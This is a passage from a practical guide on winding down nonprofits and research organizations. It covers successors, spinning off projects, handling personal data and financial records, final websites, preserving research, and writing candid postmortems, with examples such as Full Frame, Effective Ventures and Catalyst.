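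Full Frame had no single successor. It paid small stipends to 19 longtime collaborators, who agreed to promote its approach for at least 18 months. It also asked 200 people to help unpaid, and about half accepted. Its former board chair, one of the 19, called the arrangement "unproven". Volunteers can keep a guide or a method in circulation, but they are less likely to sustain a research program or a course with paying commitments. The documents that the Center for AI Policy's former researcher compiled will likewise be useful only if somebody raises money to act on them.

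Fully separating an organization's projects can take a long time. In late 2023, Effective Ventures began to turn all its projects into independent organizations or find them other homes, and expected this to take up to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave. A lawsuit or scandal involving one could harm all the others, and their needs had become too different for common policies. Each project had to choose a legal structure and, in many cases, found a new charity, which usually takes longer than founding a company. They could copy Effective Ventures' policies, but the smaller ones lost shared legal and financial staff, which is a recurring annual cost.

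The Meridian Institute planned to finish winding down less than five months after announcing its crisis. A fiscal sponsor with a dozen clients should start winding down while it can still pay its staff for at least a year.

### Personal data and archives

An organization that has advised or assessed people may hold notes from career calls, rejected applications, references or health details. A successor may find these useful, but people shared them with a particular team for a particular purpose. The safest course is to get their permission before passing anything on, as the LTFF did with its applicants, and to delete the data of those who don't answer.

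Some records must outlast the organization. A charity in England and Wales must keep its accounts, invoices and bank statements for at least six years, and NCVO's *Creating a closure plan* warns that some government funders want records kept for seven. A closing organization should therefore separate its financial records from its files on people, appoint someone to keep the financial records, and set a date for destroying them. It should also remove former employees' access to shared folders and cancel its bank cards.

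Acey calls a closed organization's final website a "tombstone site". It should state the closing date, remove the donation button and newsletter form, and direct visitors to other groups. Social media accounts should carry the same message. Hosting is cheap enough to pay for years in advance. Full Frame planned to keep its site online for at least eight years, with more free material than before. Catalyst published most of its resources under open licenses and warned readers that older pages still described its work in the present tense.

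Research groups should also preserve whatever others would need to check or reuse their results, including code, data and records of unsuccessful experiments. A result that exists only in a departed employee's cloud account is effectively lost. Material that could help someone misuse an AI system may be better kept by a trusted research group than in a public archive.

The organization can finish by emailing its closing date to AISafety.com and any other directories that list it.

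### The postmortem

A useful postmortem lets a stranger judge the explanation as well as read it. It should contain:

- the dates on which work began and ended, and whether the legal entity still exists;
- the money raised, yearly spending, and cash in hand when the board decided to close;
- the event that forced the closure and, separately, each explanation of that event and who holds it;
- which funders the organization approached, when, and what they answered;
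- its results, with the number of people who did not respond to surveys;
- the decisions its leaders would change, and what they knew at the time;
- what continues, who runs it, and whom to contact.

Real accounts tend to cover only part of this list. Knowledge Futures gave a dated history of its negotiations and said its critical mistake was relying too much on one funder, but it did not name the funder or the sum. Hale, Roberson and Swade (2026) admitted in *What our ending reveals* that Catalyst had sometimes pressured partners and rushed their work. They wrote that it had run on thin reserves even with committed funders, but they gave no figures and devoted much of the piece to what funders should do differently. FutureEverything's closing announcement gives "its reason for closing" as the spread of the digital culture it helped to create, although its earlier appeal had been about money.

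The best time to write a retrospective is a few weeks after the organization closes. Third Bit cites research showing that grief over a failed business interferes with learning from it, and suggests that a review written a month later will capture more than one written in the final week. By then, however, people have new jobs and their memories have begun to fade. An organization can collect dates, figures and short private notes from everyone before the last day and leave the interpretation for later. It can also ask for money to fund this work. The Claneil Foundation gave Full Frame $20,000 to record and share what it had learned about closing.

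#### Candor and former colleagues

A postmortem that leaves out every personal problem can mislead. If a project failed because two founders could not work together, a reader who learns only that it lacked funding may repeat the mistake. But describing personal problems can hurt former colleagues, who may be looking for work and don't have an equal chance to reply. Leaving out names doesn't protect them if the team was small, because in a team of six "our head of operations" identifies the person just as clearly.

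Mehta was considerate not to explain why Coordinal's cofounders split, but this left readers with little to learn from the splits. A writer can often say more by describing a decision instead of a person. "We gave one person three jobs and did not review this for a year" is more useful than a verdict on that person's ability. Colleagues should be able to correct facts and add a short disagreement under their own names, but not veto the whole account. The account should leave out confidential complaints and medical matters.

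Organizations that follow legal advice can end up saying too little. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures followed its lawyers' advice and restricted what its staff and board members could say in public. Its leadership later concluded that the policy had seriously damaged trust and made it harder for others to understand what had happened, though it may also have prevented lawsuits. They had repeatedly underestimated how long the legal proceedings would last. Few small closures carry that much legal risk. When one does, the board can ask its lawyer which facts it must withhold and for how long, publish the rest, and set a date to review the restrictions.
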